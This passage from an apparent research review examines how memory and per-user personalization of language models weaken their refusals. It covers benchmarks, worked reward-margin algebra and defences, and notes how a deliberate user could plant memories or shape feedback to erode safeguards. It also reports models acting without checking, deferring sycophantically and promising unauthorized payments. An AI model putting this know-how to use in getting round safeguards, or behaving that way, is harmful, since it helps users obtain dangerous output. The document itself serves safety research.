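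To find out which memories raise the rate of harmful responses, Guo and colleagues added new conversations to some of the histories, each about one theme: irritability, depression, disease, money problems or loneliness. The conversations were harmless, and the requests stayed the same. With GPT-4o and LDAgent, the harmful-response rate rose mainly in the categories that matched the added theme. In other categories it stayed about the same or fell. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that any extra text weakens the effect of a model's safety training.

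The amount of memory still matters. GPT-4o-mini's rate in the two systems tested rose from 25–26% with one retrieved memory to 31–32% with ten, perhaps because a larger selection is more likely to include a match. Adding a written profile of the user to three memories had a bigger effect, raising the rate from about 28% to 33.6% in LDAgent and from 28.7% to 35.4% in MemOS.

Guo and colleagues also wrote 1,986 harmful requests tailored to the personas' lives. Without memory, Qwen3-235B answered about the same share of these as of the generic requests. With MemOS, it answered 29.3% of the tailored requests and 23.2% of the generic ones. The tailored rate ranged from 15.9% for a persona with a routine daily life to 40.8% for one who had lost close relatives and relied on the assistant emotionally. GPT-4o-mini answered more of the tailored requests than the generic ones even without memory, and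 memory raised its rate by a similar amount on both sets, between five and six percentage points.

Hidden states in Qwen3-8B fit this account. Without memories in the input, the states for harmful requests lay close to those for known harmful prompts. Adding memories moved them toward the states for harmless prompts. Asif and Amiri found that fine-tuning shifts hidden states by changing the weights, whereas here the input text alone shifted them. But Guo and colleagues examined only a projection of one small model's states and didn't test whether reversing the shift would restore refusals.

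**Newer models.** All five base models are now old, but Zhang and colleagues ran PS-Bench requests on more recent ones, using three of the same memory systems and OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer. Without memory, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no harmful responses, and Gemini 3 Pro gave them 2.0% of the time. With memory, the rates rose to 11–14% for GPT-5.1, 17.5–22% for Claude and 8–11.5% for Gemini.

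A rise is plausible, but its size is less certain. For GPT-4o-mini, Zhang and colleagues' rates for A-Mem, Mem0 and MemOS match those in PS-Bench to the first decimal. Independent measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely, especially since the two groups name different classifiers as judges and report very different rates without memory (2.5% and 23.1%). If Zhang and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini column combines figures from two judges, it exaggerates the effect of memory. PS-Bench didn't include the newer models, so their columns can't be checked this way.

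### Summaries, transcripts and long use

Guo and colleagues conclude that abstract memories do the least harm and detailed ones the most. They contrast Mem0, which stores condensed facts, with A-Mem and MemOS, which keep more detail about particular episodes. Their table only partly supports this conclusion. Mem0 has the lowest rate on four of the five models, but A-Mem has the lowest on GPT-4o. Averaged over the five models, the rate is 21.8% with Mem0 and 25–26% with each of the others, compared with 13.4% without memory. Adding memory made more difference than the choice of system. The systems also differ in how they search and organize memories, so Mem0's advantage may have little to do with abstraction.

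Other work suggests that summaries can be the riskier form. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied office assistants that accumulate memories over thousands of harmless tasks. They froze the memory after $\ell$ interactions and gave the assistant a fixed set of test inputs $\mathcal{T}$, so that changes in the incoming work couldn't distort the result. Their measure is

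$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{T}} U_a(x, \ell)$$

where $U_a(x,\ell)$ is 1 if memory system $a$ leads to an unsafe response, the same model without memory responds safely, and the unsafe content can be traced to a retrieved memory. Otherwise it is 0.

For most of the eight memory systems, this rate rose as the history grew. Systems that searched widely through old memories reached 0.3–0.5 on two synthetic workloads, while one that kept mainly recent exchanges stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Shuffling the interactions didn't remove the trend. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose the test inputs because they tended to cause violations, so the results don't estimate how often failures happen in normal use.

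Systems that retrieved summaries tended to have more violations than those that retrieved the original text. In one example, two emails listed severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees. The system summarized these amounts as a range, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000, which nobody had authorized.

*The Memory Trap* supports the same conclusion. Liang and colleagues reused the notes from the coding chores in simulated high-stakes tasks, where the models should have checked before acting. With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without checking in 35–81% of episodes, compared with under 1% without memory. Raw transcripts of the same chores raised the rate to 10–60%, less than the notes did in every comparison for these two models. So the models overgeneralized both when they wrote the notes and when they used them.

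Both studies measured leaks and unsafe actions rather than answers to harmful requests, so they don't directly refute the claim about refusals. A summary may drop the personal details that would make a harmful request look reasonable, but it may also drop the limits the user set, so a provider can't assume that condensing memories makes them safe.

### Attempts to keep memory and lose the harm

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the memories in place. Before the model answers, an extra step checks the retrieved memories for any that might make the request seem justified. If it finds some, it generates a two-to-four-sentence reminder to the model not to use personal information to excuse or soften its response to something unsafe.

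They tested this on GPT-4o-mini with three memory systems. The harmful-response rate fell from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU and from 29.7% to 24.1% with A-Mem, an average relative cut of 27.4%. On questions about past conversations, scores hardly changed for MemOS and MemU, but A-Mem's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, fell from about 30 to 24 in one of the paper's tables and to 21 in another.

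Guo and colleagues read slightly too much into the improvement when they take it as evidence that intent legitimation causes most of the damage. With MemOS and MemU, the rate fell below the 23.1% GPT-4o-mini had without memory, so the reminder must do more than cancel the effect of the memories. It tells the model to refuse several kinds of harmful content, which would probably help even if the user had no history. The utility test also couldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests.

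An alternative is to pass fewer memories to the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this on PersistBench, which tests two other side effects of memory. In cross-domain leakage, a model brings a memory into a conversation where it doesn't belong. In sycophancy, it goes along with a user's stored beliefs when the question calls for an objective answer. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, at 4% and 59%.

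These rates are high partly because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any one of three responses was bad. But memory clearly contributes, because replacing the memories with those from other cases cut leakage failures by a factor of 2 to 12, and turning memory off greatly reduced sycophancy.

PersistBench found that models often treated stored information about the user as true. When the stored profile claimed expertise, the average failure rate was 92%. A model that defers to a claimed expert on factual questions might also defer on dangerous requests, but PersistBench doesn't measure refusals, so it can't show whether this happens.

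When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories above a strict similarity threshold, average leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the model failed to use helpful memories in 97% of the cases that needed them, up from 20%. Similarity is also an awkward criterion for protecting refusals, because the memories that weaken them in PS-Bench are the ones that match the request.

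### When knowing the user makes a model safer

The clearest result in the other direction comes from PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, including health, money and relationships. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. Each model answers every question twice, first with the question alone and then with a structured description of the user, which can include age, profession, emotional state and any history of self-harm. With the description, the average safety score of six models rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, which is the 43.2% improvement that Luo and colleagues cite.

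This is compatible with PS-Bench because the two benchmarks test different behavior, so one model could improve on PENGUIN and get worse on PS-Bench. PENGUIN's questions are sensitive but legitimate, such as whether to leave a partner of five years. The model is supposed to answer them, and information about the user helps it identify who might be at risk. In PS-Bench the model is supposed to refuse, and the same kind of information makes it less likely to.

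PENGUIN also differs in its scoring, which combines sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the answer suits the user. A model that knows nothing about the user can hardly do well on the last of these, so part of the gain comes from how the score is defined. Later benchmarks found similar results on questions of this kind. In *CASTLE* (2026), student profiles raised the average safety scores of all six models shown, and *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) found gains in eight models that also take images.

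*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) did use harmful requests, and its results are harder to reconcile. Yildirim gave AI agents 176 tasks with no information about the user, a short bio mentioning an office job and ordinary hobbies, or the same bio plus a sentence disclosing a mental health condition. DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of harmful tasks without a bio, 56.8% with the bio and 61.9% with the disclosure added. Most other models showed the same pattern.

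The likely explanation is again how well the bio matches the request. An office job and a liking for films don't explain why somebody would want help with a crime, and a model may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability. PS-Bench likewise found that memories unrelated to a request had little effect or a slightly protective one. The added caution in Yildirim's experiment also extended to harmless tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% without a bio and 46.0% with the disclosure. The effects were modest, not all of them remained significant after statistical correction, and a simple jailbreak reduced DeepSeek's refusals to zero with or without a bio.

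Bare facts about identity may affect refusals less in more capable models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability on 16 models, using harmless classification tasks. The more capable the model, the less the persona affected how often it refused.

### What a determined user could gain

Nearly all of this evidence concerns honest users. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who deliberately shapes their stored memories through ordinary conversation, but measure the risk with PS-Bench-style cases rather than with a user who adapts to the model's responses. The studies therefore establish that stored context can weaken refusals, but not how far someone could weaken them on purpose.

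A deliberate user could exceed the published rates by planting memories that match a harmful request, which an honest user's memories do only by chance. However, the rates may be lower in a real product, because the provider's system decides what to store and may filter it, and separate classifiers still check the request and the response. PS-Bench tested base models connected to research memory systems, without the full set of safeguards around a consumer assistant.

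Even without those protections, the effect was partial. In PS-Bench's main test, no combination gave harmful responses to more than 31% of requests on average, whereas training on ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8% on a different test. Memory also reaches the model as text, and users can already type text about themselves into any conversation. Memory mainly adds persistence, and perhaps some credibility if the model gives its stored notes more weight than a claim the user has just made.

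This persistent effect is easy to undo by resetting the memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested a narrower version of this with agents that had saved a user's mistaken claim as guidance. Editing the saved note reduced failures to the level caused by the current session alone.

However, a reset has to reach every place where the information is stored, which in ChatGPT includes more than the saved notes. Guo and colleagues add that a system might store its own permissive answers and later retrieve them as further justification. They tested each request in isolation, so they didn't measure whether this happens.

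## What individual reward models and per-user adapters do to refusals

Unlike stored memories, learned-preference personalization trains parameters for each user, from a few weights over shared scoring functions to a private adapter with millions of parameters. Researchers have mostly tested how well these systems match people's tastes and have rarely counted refusals. For the smallest systems, simple algebra shows how far a user can weaken refusals.

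### A few weights over shared reward functions

Most people won't give enough feedback to train a good reward model of their own. Several research groups therefore learn a small set of scoring functions from many users at once and give each user a personal mixture of them. The reward for user $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

where everyone shares the functions $\phi_k$ and only the weights $w_k$ belong to the user. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, require the weights to be at least 0 and to add up to 1. When a new user arrives, their system leaves the shared functions alone and fits only the weights to that user's choices between pairs of answers.

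This restriction limits what any user can do to refusals. Take a harmful request, a refusal and a compliant answer, and let $m_k$ be the score that function $k$ gives the refusal minus the score it gives the compliant answer. A positive margin means that the function favors refusing. The user's own margin is then

$$m_u = \sum_k w_k m_k \ \ge\ \min_k m_k$$

because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest term. If every shared function favors refusing a request, so does the reward of every possible user, whatever feedback they give.

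Suppose there are three functions, with margins of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.2. A user with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has a margin of +0.72, and even a user who puts all the weight on the second function has a margin of +0.5. Adding just one more function, a fourth with a margin of −1.5, breaks the guarantee. A user with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 then has a margin of −0.48, so their reward favors compliance.

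Such a function could appear without anyone intending it, because the system learns the shared functions from users' choices too. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built a similar system called PReF and had GPT-4 describe what its functions measured. The descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Refusals are usually short, so a function that rewards elaborate answers would probably score a long compliant answer above a refusal, even if the users whose choices produced it only liked detail.

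### From a score to a behavior

A reward that favors compliance doesn't necessarily produce a model that complies. If the provider trains the model on the reward with the usual penalty for drifting from the original, the best possible result is

$$\pi_u(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_u(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Treating refusal and compliance as two options with one score each, the odds of compliance are

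$$\frac{p_u}{1-p_u} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{-m_u/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's probability of complying. The table applies this to the user with a margin of −0.48. The last column shows a harmless preference of the same strength, such as one for informal answers, which the original model gives half the time.

| $\beta$ | Compliance, starting at 1% | Compliance, starting at 0.1% | Informal answers, starting at 50% |
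|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 11% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 1.1% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.3% | 72% |

The same reward can therefore remove most of a model's refusals or hardly affect them. A larger $\beta$ preserves more refusals but also makes the model adapt less to each user's preferences. The result also depends on the starting refusal rate, so thorough safety training of the shared model still helps after personalization.

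This formula depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a provider that sets $\beta$ carefully must also limit the size of the rewards. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 prevents a user from inflating them.

### Weights without that restriction

PReF allows a user's weights to be any real numbers and only discourages large ones with a penalty on their squares. A negative weight reverses a function's preference. With the original three functions, all of which favor refusing, weights of −0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 give a margin of −0.23. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for PReF as published.

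Making the functions favor refusal more strongly wouldn't fix this. For weights of a given overall size, the lowest margin a user can reach is

$$-\,\|w\|\,\|m\|$$

where $m$ is the list of the functions' margins. Larger margins give a user with negative weights more to turn around. With the three functions above and weights of overall size 1, the lowest possible margin is about −2.4, far below the −0.48 in the earlier example.

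A few weights can have a noticeable effect. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, learned each person's weights from 15 choices, and showed them personalized answers alongside GPT-4o's usual ones. The volunteers preferred the personalized answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The study did not measure refusals.

How the provider applies the reward also matters. In some of the PReF experiments, a model wrote several drafts and the system chose the one with the highest score. If each draft independently complies with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ drafts complies with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which is about 15% for $p = 1\%$ and $N = 16$. Even if the reward always favors compliance, the system can't comply more often than this, because it can only choose from what the original model writes.

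*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts every user from the same set of weights and adjusts them with a few gradient steps. Nothing in the update keeps the weights positive, so the guarantee fails here too, although taking only a few small steps keeps each user near the shared starting point. The greater worry for refusals is that the training method emphasizes users whose preferences are hard to learn. This helps people with unusual tastes, but if some people in the training population consistently preferred compliance with harmful requests, their preferences might well count as hard to learn, and the shared functions would then adapt to them.

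### Keeping refusals out of the user's control

A provider that uses shared functions can test them once on harmful requests instead of testing every user's reward. If every function passes and the weights follow LoRe's restriction, every user's reward passes too. This holds only for the requests and answers tested, but the provider doesn't have to repeat the test when it adds users.

Demanding that every function favor refusal may be unrealistic, since functions for length or tone have no reason to. The provider could instead reserve a fixed share $c$ of the total reward for a safety function that users can't reweight:

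$$r_u = c\,\phi_{\mathrm{safe}} + (1-c)\sum_k w_k \phi_k$$

If the safety function has a margin of 2.0 and the worst of the others has −1.5, refusal earns the higher reward for every user once $c$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. That is a large share of the reward to take away from personalization. A cleaner design would have a shared safety model decide whether to refuse and use the personal reward only to choose among acceptable answers, so users' preferences could still shape nearly everything else about an answer.

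### Small shifts inside the model

Other systems personalize the model's hidden states directly. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, reduce what the system trains for each user to eight numbers. Their method, LINEUP, first uses the person's history and current request to choose a mixture of shared LoRA components. It then shifts the hidden state at layer $\ell$ from $h_\ell$ to

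$$h_\ell + V_\ell\, c_u$$

at selected positions in the text, where $c_u$ is the user's list of eight numbers and $V_\ell$ is a matrix that all users share. LINEUP did better than the other methods on all 12 measures across six tasks, including one that trains 4.19 million parameters for each user.

Eight numbers can move the hidden state in at most eight directions at each layer, and those directions are the same for every user. A provider could compare them with the model's refusal directions, which Asif and Amiri located, and remove any overlap. That would block the most direct effect on refusals, but a shift at one layer can still have indirect effects at later layers.

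The earlier guarantee doesn't extend to the mixture of LoRA components, even though its mixing weights are positive and add up to 1, as in LoRe. The guarantee relies on scores combining linearly, but a model's behavior isn't a linear function of its parameters. Components that are safe separately could therefore be unsafe when mixed.

The number of trained parameters can also be a misleading guide to how much an adapter affects refusals. *PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) first learns one shift in the hidden states for all users, then a smaller one for each user. The personal shift uses only 0.001% to 0.012% of the model's parameters, but these also set the shift's directions, which LINEUP's eight numbers do not. *PerFit* cites earlier work in which a single vector was enough to control a trait such as harmlessness. A tiny personal shift could therefore greatly reduce refusals if it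 learned the wrong direction.

### Turning a profile into an adapter

Profile-to-PEFT gives each user a complete LoRA adapter but doesn't train it on that user's data. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, trained a second neural network to write the adapter:

1. The base model summarizes the user's history, and a search adds the past interactions most relevant to the current request. If the user already has a written profile, the system uses that instead.
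2. A fixed encoder turns this text into a vector.
3. For each part of the model that needs an adapter, the network takes the vector and a label for that part and outputs the two thin LoRA matrices.

Generating an adapter takes 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds to train one on the user's history. Training the network that generates the adapters takes about seven and a half hours, so this approach saves time overall only after roughly 1,450 users.

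The user can influence the adapter only through the profile, so they can get only adapters that the network can produce. The network learned to produce adapters for imitating what users wrote next, on tasks such as tagging movies and writing headlines. This probably makes an adapter that removes refusals less likely than if the user could train one directly. But the training objective doesn't rule it out, and the published tests measure personalization and speed, not refusals.

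Tan and colleagues tested the network on people unlike those it was trained on. Classification accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 53.2% for the base model. Shuffling the profiles reduced it to 53.5%, so the content of the profile affects the adapter. However, none of these users were trying to get a particular result. Tan and colleagues warn that someone could craft a profile that makes the model mislead or manipulate a user, and they call for ways to audit both the data and the personalized models.

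The approach combines features of stored context and learned weights. If the same profile were given to the model as text, its effects on refusals would resemble those of memory. Once the network has turned the profile into an adapter, the adapter changes how the model processes every request, but deleting the profile and discarding the adapter still restores the standard model. Checking the adapter in advance is difficult because a user with a long history may get a different one for each request.

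### A reward model trained on one person

Training an individual reward model adjusts the whole scorer, or a LoRA adapter attached to it, to fit one person's choices, with no shared functions to limit it. The best evidence on safety comes from *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compared eight methods on three datasets, using LLaMA-2-7B as the base model.

The safety test started with a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning. After further training on users' preferences, the model was scored on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The score is the share of pairs in which the model rates the better answer higher. The published safety scores cover three methods: an individual model for each user, one model trained on everyone's pooled feedback, and a pooled model that also sees the user's ID.

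| Reward model | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Individual | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Pooled | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Pooled, with user ID | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Individual training lowered safety by 4 points on Personal-LLM and 10 on P-SOUPS, but did not lower it on TL;DR. P-SOUPS preferences concern expertise, informativeness and style, so training on matters of taste was enough to make the model worse at judging safety.

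In Dong and colleagues' detailed results, an individual model's safety score fell by at most 10 points and its reasoning score by at most 7. They summarize their results as a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests, which overstates the decline for individual models. The falls of more than 20 points came from the two pooled models on P-SOUPS.

A single model trained on everyone's preferences lost more safety than the individual models on all three datasets. This is evidence against personalization as the cause of the damage, and further training on preferences seems to be risky in itself. The P-SOUPS users disagree by design, and the single model predicted their choices no better than chance. Training on contradictory labels may have damaged it more than training on one consistent set would have.

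None of these users was trying to weaken refusals, so the result doesn't show that pooling is useless against someone who is. Another finding by Dong and colleagues shows why an individual model might help such a person. One simulated user in Personal-LLM disagreed with the majority on most choices. The pooled model predicted that user's preferences correctly 35% of the time, compared with 71% for the individual model. An individual model would presumably follow an unusual preference for harmful help just as closely.

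The datasets limit what can be concluded from the figures. P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM are synthetic, with perfectly consistent users, and only these two showed a loss from individual training. TL;DR uses five real people's judgments of summaries, which leave less room for disagreement. Dong and colleagues also tested only reward models, not assistants trained with them. A score of 0.82 means that the model preferred the worse answer in 18% of the safety pairs, up from 8%. Some of those errors may concern harmless requests that deserve an answer. Whether the other errors would lead an assistant to comply with harmful requests depends on the size of the reward margins and on $\beta$.

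### An adapter trained on the user's own data

The user has the most influence when the system trains an adapter on their history. The standard method is OPPU ("One PEFT Per User", where PEFT means parameter-efficient fine-tuning). It adds a private LoRA adapter to a model already adapted to the task and trains the adapter to reproduce the user's past outputs. The objective is the same as in a fine-tuning job and has no term that protects refusals.

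These adapters can change behavior considerably. In Liu and colleagues' tests, OPPU tagged movies as the user would 60.0% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a shared adapter. However, much of what one user's adapter learns is common to other users' adapters. Sui and colleagues found that 32 directions learned from other users' adapters, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the change in a new user's adapter, measured by squared size. This is weak evidence about safety, because the rest of the change could still affect refusals.

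Luo and colleagues warn that training on a user's data may gradually erode a model's safety even if the data is benign. But the evidence they cite is the 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, which didn't use the kind of data a personalization pipeline would collect.

The closest direct measurement of refusals comes from role-playing. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, each on the dialogue and knowledge of one character. The average refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. The rate varied widely by character. A model trained to be Freddy Krueger, the killer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5% of the requests, while one trained to be Queen Catherine refused 94.0%. Models trained to be villains generally refused less often than those trained to be neutral or kind characters.

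If real users' adapters behave similarly, an average refusal rate could hide a few people whose models have lost most of their refusals. Somebody who writes in a hostile or theatrical style might end up with a less safe model without asking for harmful help. But real users' data would presumably be more varied and less extreme than data from movie villains.

*DataShield* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards. It found that the fine-tuned models could still recognize harmful requests but had become more compliant in general. Personal data might easily have this effect. Someone's history with an assistant consists mostly of requests that the assistant fulfilled, and people probably give more positive feedback to help than to refusals. An adapter's training data drawn from that history would therefore contain many examples of compliance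 and few of refusal.

Personalization may also continue for months or years, with each update building on the last. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained a single LoRA adapter on three tasks in succession, with 500 examples of each, for three models of about a billion parameters. The tasks were classifying central bank statements, answering science questions and doing arithmetic. After each task, they measured how far the model's next-token probabilities $p_k$ had moved from the original's $p_0$ on a fixed set of prompts $R$:

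$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\sum_{y} p_k(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_k(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

This drift is 0 for an unchanged model. After all three tasks, it was 8.0 for Gemma, 3.8 for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen. Gemma's average accuracy fell from 52% after the first task to 32% after the third, while Qwen's rose from 52% to 59%. Arithmetic caused the largest increase in drift for every model, whether it came first or last.

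Paula and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and changes in refusals can't be inferred from their drift figures. Raising compliance from 1% to 55%, as in the worked example, takes a drift of only about 1.9 on the harmful request itself. The small models drifted further than that on the reference prompts, so they could have lost many of their refusals. They could just as well have become more likely to refuse, because drift measures how far a model has moved but not in which direction.

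None of these studies, and apparently no other published experiment, tests whether users can make a per-user model stop refusing by deliberately shaping their feedback or history. The fine-tuning results suggest that this would work on private adapters if the training data contained enough compliant answers to harmful requests, but they don't show whether a user could get such data into a personalization pipeline.

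### Repairing personal adapters

Zhao and colleagues also tried to keep the character and restore the refusals. Their method, SaRFT, gives the original model two different system prompts, one describing the character and one that also encourages unsafe behavior. For each training example $(x, y)$, it computes

$$s_{\mathrm{role}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{role}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad s_{\mathrm{unsafe}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{unsafe}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

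If the second score is higher, the example fits the unsafe prompt better than the character alone. The method still trains on such examples but penalizes drift from the original model on them. It flagged about 40% of Freddy Krueger's examples and 20% of Stephen Hawking's.

The table gives refusal rates averaged over three sets of harmful requests and ten characters, from runs in which training changed all of the model's weights. SaRFT also did better than the alternatives when training used LoRA.

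| Model | Original | After role-play training | With SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

Role-playing scores stayed about the same as with ordinary training. The drift penalty seems to matter more than the choice of examples. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to randomly chosen examples, LLaMA's refusal rate still rose to 82.9%, most of the improvement. This is encouraging for personalization, since a provider could add the penalty to every user's training without precisely identifying the dangerous data.

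ROSE, another method tested, adjusts the model's output during generation without changing its training. It brought LLaMA's refusal rate back to 94.5%, almost the original level, but kept less than half of the improvement in role-playing.

A provider could instead correct an adapter after training. *CSULoRA* (2026) compares a base model with its safety-trained version to estimate which changes in the weights matter for alignment. It then splits the adapter's update into parts, keeps the part most consistent with alignment, and shrinks the others according to how poorly they fit. The correction needs no retraining and adds no parameters, so a provider could apply it automatically to each user's adapter. In tests with adversarial fine-tuning, it substantially lowered the harmful-response rate and kept most of the gains on the intended task. But the comparison only approximately identifies the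 weight changes that matter for safety, so it may miss some of them or include unrelated ones.

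## Cost, accounts and identity

A small fine-tuning job costs a few dollars and ChatGPT's memory is free, so cost rarely limits which route a user can take. The routes differ more in who may sign up, what they have to prove and what they could lose. These differences grew in 2026 because OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service.

### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI is phasing out the creation of fine-tuning jobs, according to its deprecations page. On May 7, 2026, it stopped letting organizations start a fine-tuning job if they had never run one. On July 2, it extended the restriction to organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to create jobs on January 6, 2027.

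Fine-tuned models work only until OpenAI shuts down their base model, which will happen on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 at the last opportunity will have little more than a week to use the result. Changes to the weights persist across conversations but are lost when the model is shut down. Stored memories are text, so a provider can pass them on to the next model.

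OpenAI's timeline gives no reason for the closure. In a post on the company's forum, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer who quoted its email guessed that the aim was to save money. No public evidence shows that misuse was the cause. The timeline covers only self-serve fine-tuning, so OpenAI could still make private arrangements with large customers.

OpenAI now offers fine-tuning only to organizations that were already using it before the cutoff, which leaves personalization as the only one of the two routes open to everyone else there. Paying or providing an identity document doesn't change an organization's eligibility. Other companies still offer fine-tuning, including one that offers it on OpenAI's own models.

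### Who still fine-tunes closed models

A closed model is one whose developer doesn't publish the weights. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all still fine-tune closed models for their cloud customers.

Microsoft does so through Foundry, its AI platform on the Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists three sizes of GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini as generally available, and GPT-5 only as a private preview. It also lists GPT-4o, but new customers had to start by March 31, 2026, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog. Existing customers can run their versions of GPT-4o on Azure until March 31, 2027, 11 weeks after OpenAI turns off its own. For GPT-4.1, Microsoft promises a year of use after training ends. Microsoft is still expanding the service, and announced in April that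 customers could train o4-mini from more than 13 regions at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026).

Amazon's service is Bedrock. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several Amazon Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite, and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024.

Google's fine-tuning service, formerly Vertex AI, is now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud lists training prices for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and three older Gemini 2.5 models. The older models may not remain available for long. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a customer with a running service pointed out that Google had scheduled Gemini 2.5 Pro to shut down on October 17, 2026, and asked what would happen to the tuned versions.

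None of these companies lets a new customer freely tune the best closed models it sells. Google's price list includes Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash but gives no training rate for either. The restriction limits what a user gains by removing refusals, because a model can't provide dangerous help that is beyond its abilities. ChatGPT's memory, by contrast, works with much newer models than GPT-4.1. A user who wants a strong model to stop refusing may therefore have to choose between fine-tuning an older or smaller model, which can change it a lot, and personalizing a better one, which has a partial and uncertain effect.

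The same cloud companies also fine-tune open-weight models. AWS added reinforcement fine-tuning for models from OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta to SageMaker AI, another Amazon service (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026), and Google charges $6.72 per million training tokens for Llama 3.3 70B. These services save customers from running their own hardware, but they matter little here because anyone who can download the weights can change the model without a fine-tuning API or a personalization pipeline, and without a provider checking the data.

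### Accounts and identity checks

Microsoft's prerequisites for fine-tuning are an Azure subscription, a Foundry project and a role with permission to deploy models. They don't include a government ID. Anyone can open a subscription for free. A company's administrator may refuse to grant an employee the required role, but someone who opens their own subscription has no administrator above them.

Google's requirements look similar. HexDocs' *Model Fine-Tuning Guide*, written for users of a software library, lists a Google Cloud project with active billing as a requirement. One solo developer, worried by the word "enterprise" in the new name, asked in *Can non-enterprise users still access gemini, nano banana, and veo models* whether people with a personal Gmail account could still fine-tune. Someone replied that they could, but this was that person's understanding and not an official rule.

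Google has sometimes controlled access more tightly. In *Allowlist request*, a customer whose project didn't offer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for tuning asked for permission to tune it, and supplied a project ID, billing status and intended use. A provider could learn more about a customer's purpose by reviewing such a request than from a payment card. The model now has an ordinary training price, so the restriction may have been temporary.

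Opening a paid cloud account normally requires a name, a phone number and a payment card. These details help trace the account to a person, since the bank has usually checked who holds the card, but they are weaker proof of identity than an identity document.

According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company also requires a business check, an identity check or both for some products, models and programs. The identity check requires a photo of an original, physical government ID and may require a selfie. The business check can involve official registration records and a review of the organization's activities or intended use of OpenAI's products. Each person can verify only one account or organization. Someone who fails the check keeps the access they already had. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its remaining fine-tuning customers need either check.

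A consumer account requires much less. ChatGPT's memory requires an account to store a user's history, but not a subscription. Subscribers also provide a payment card, but this doesn't establish their profession or purpose.

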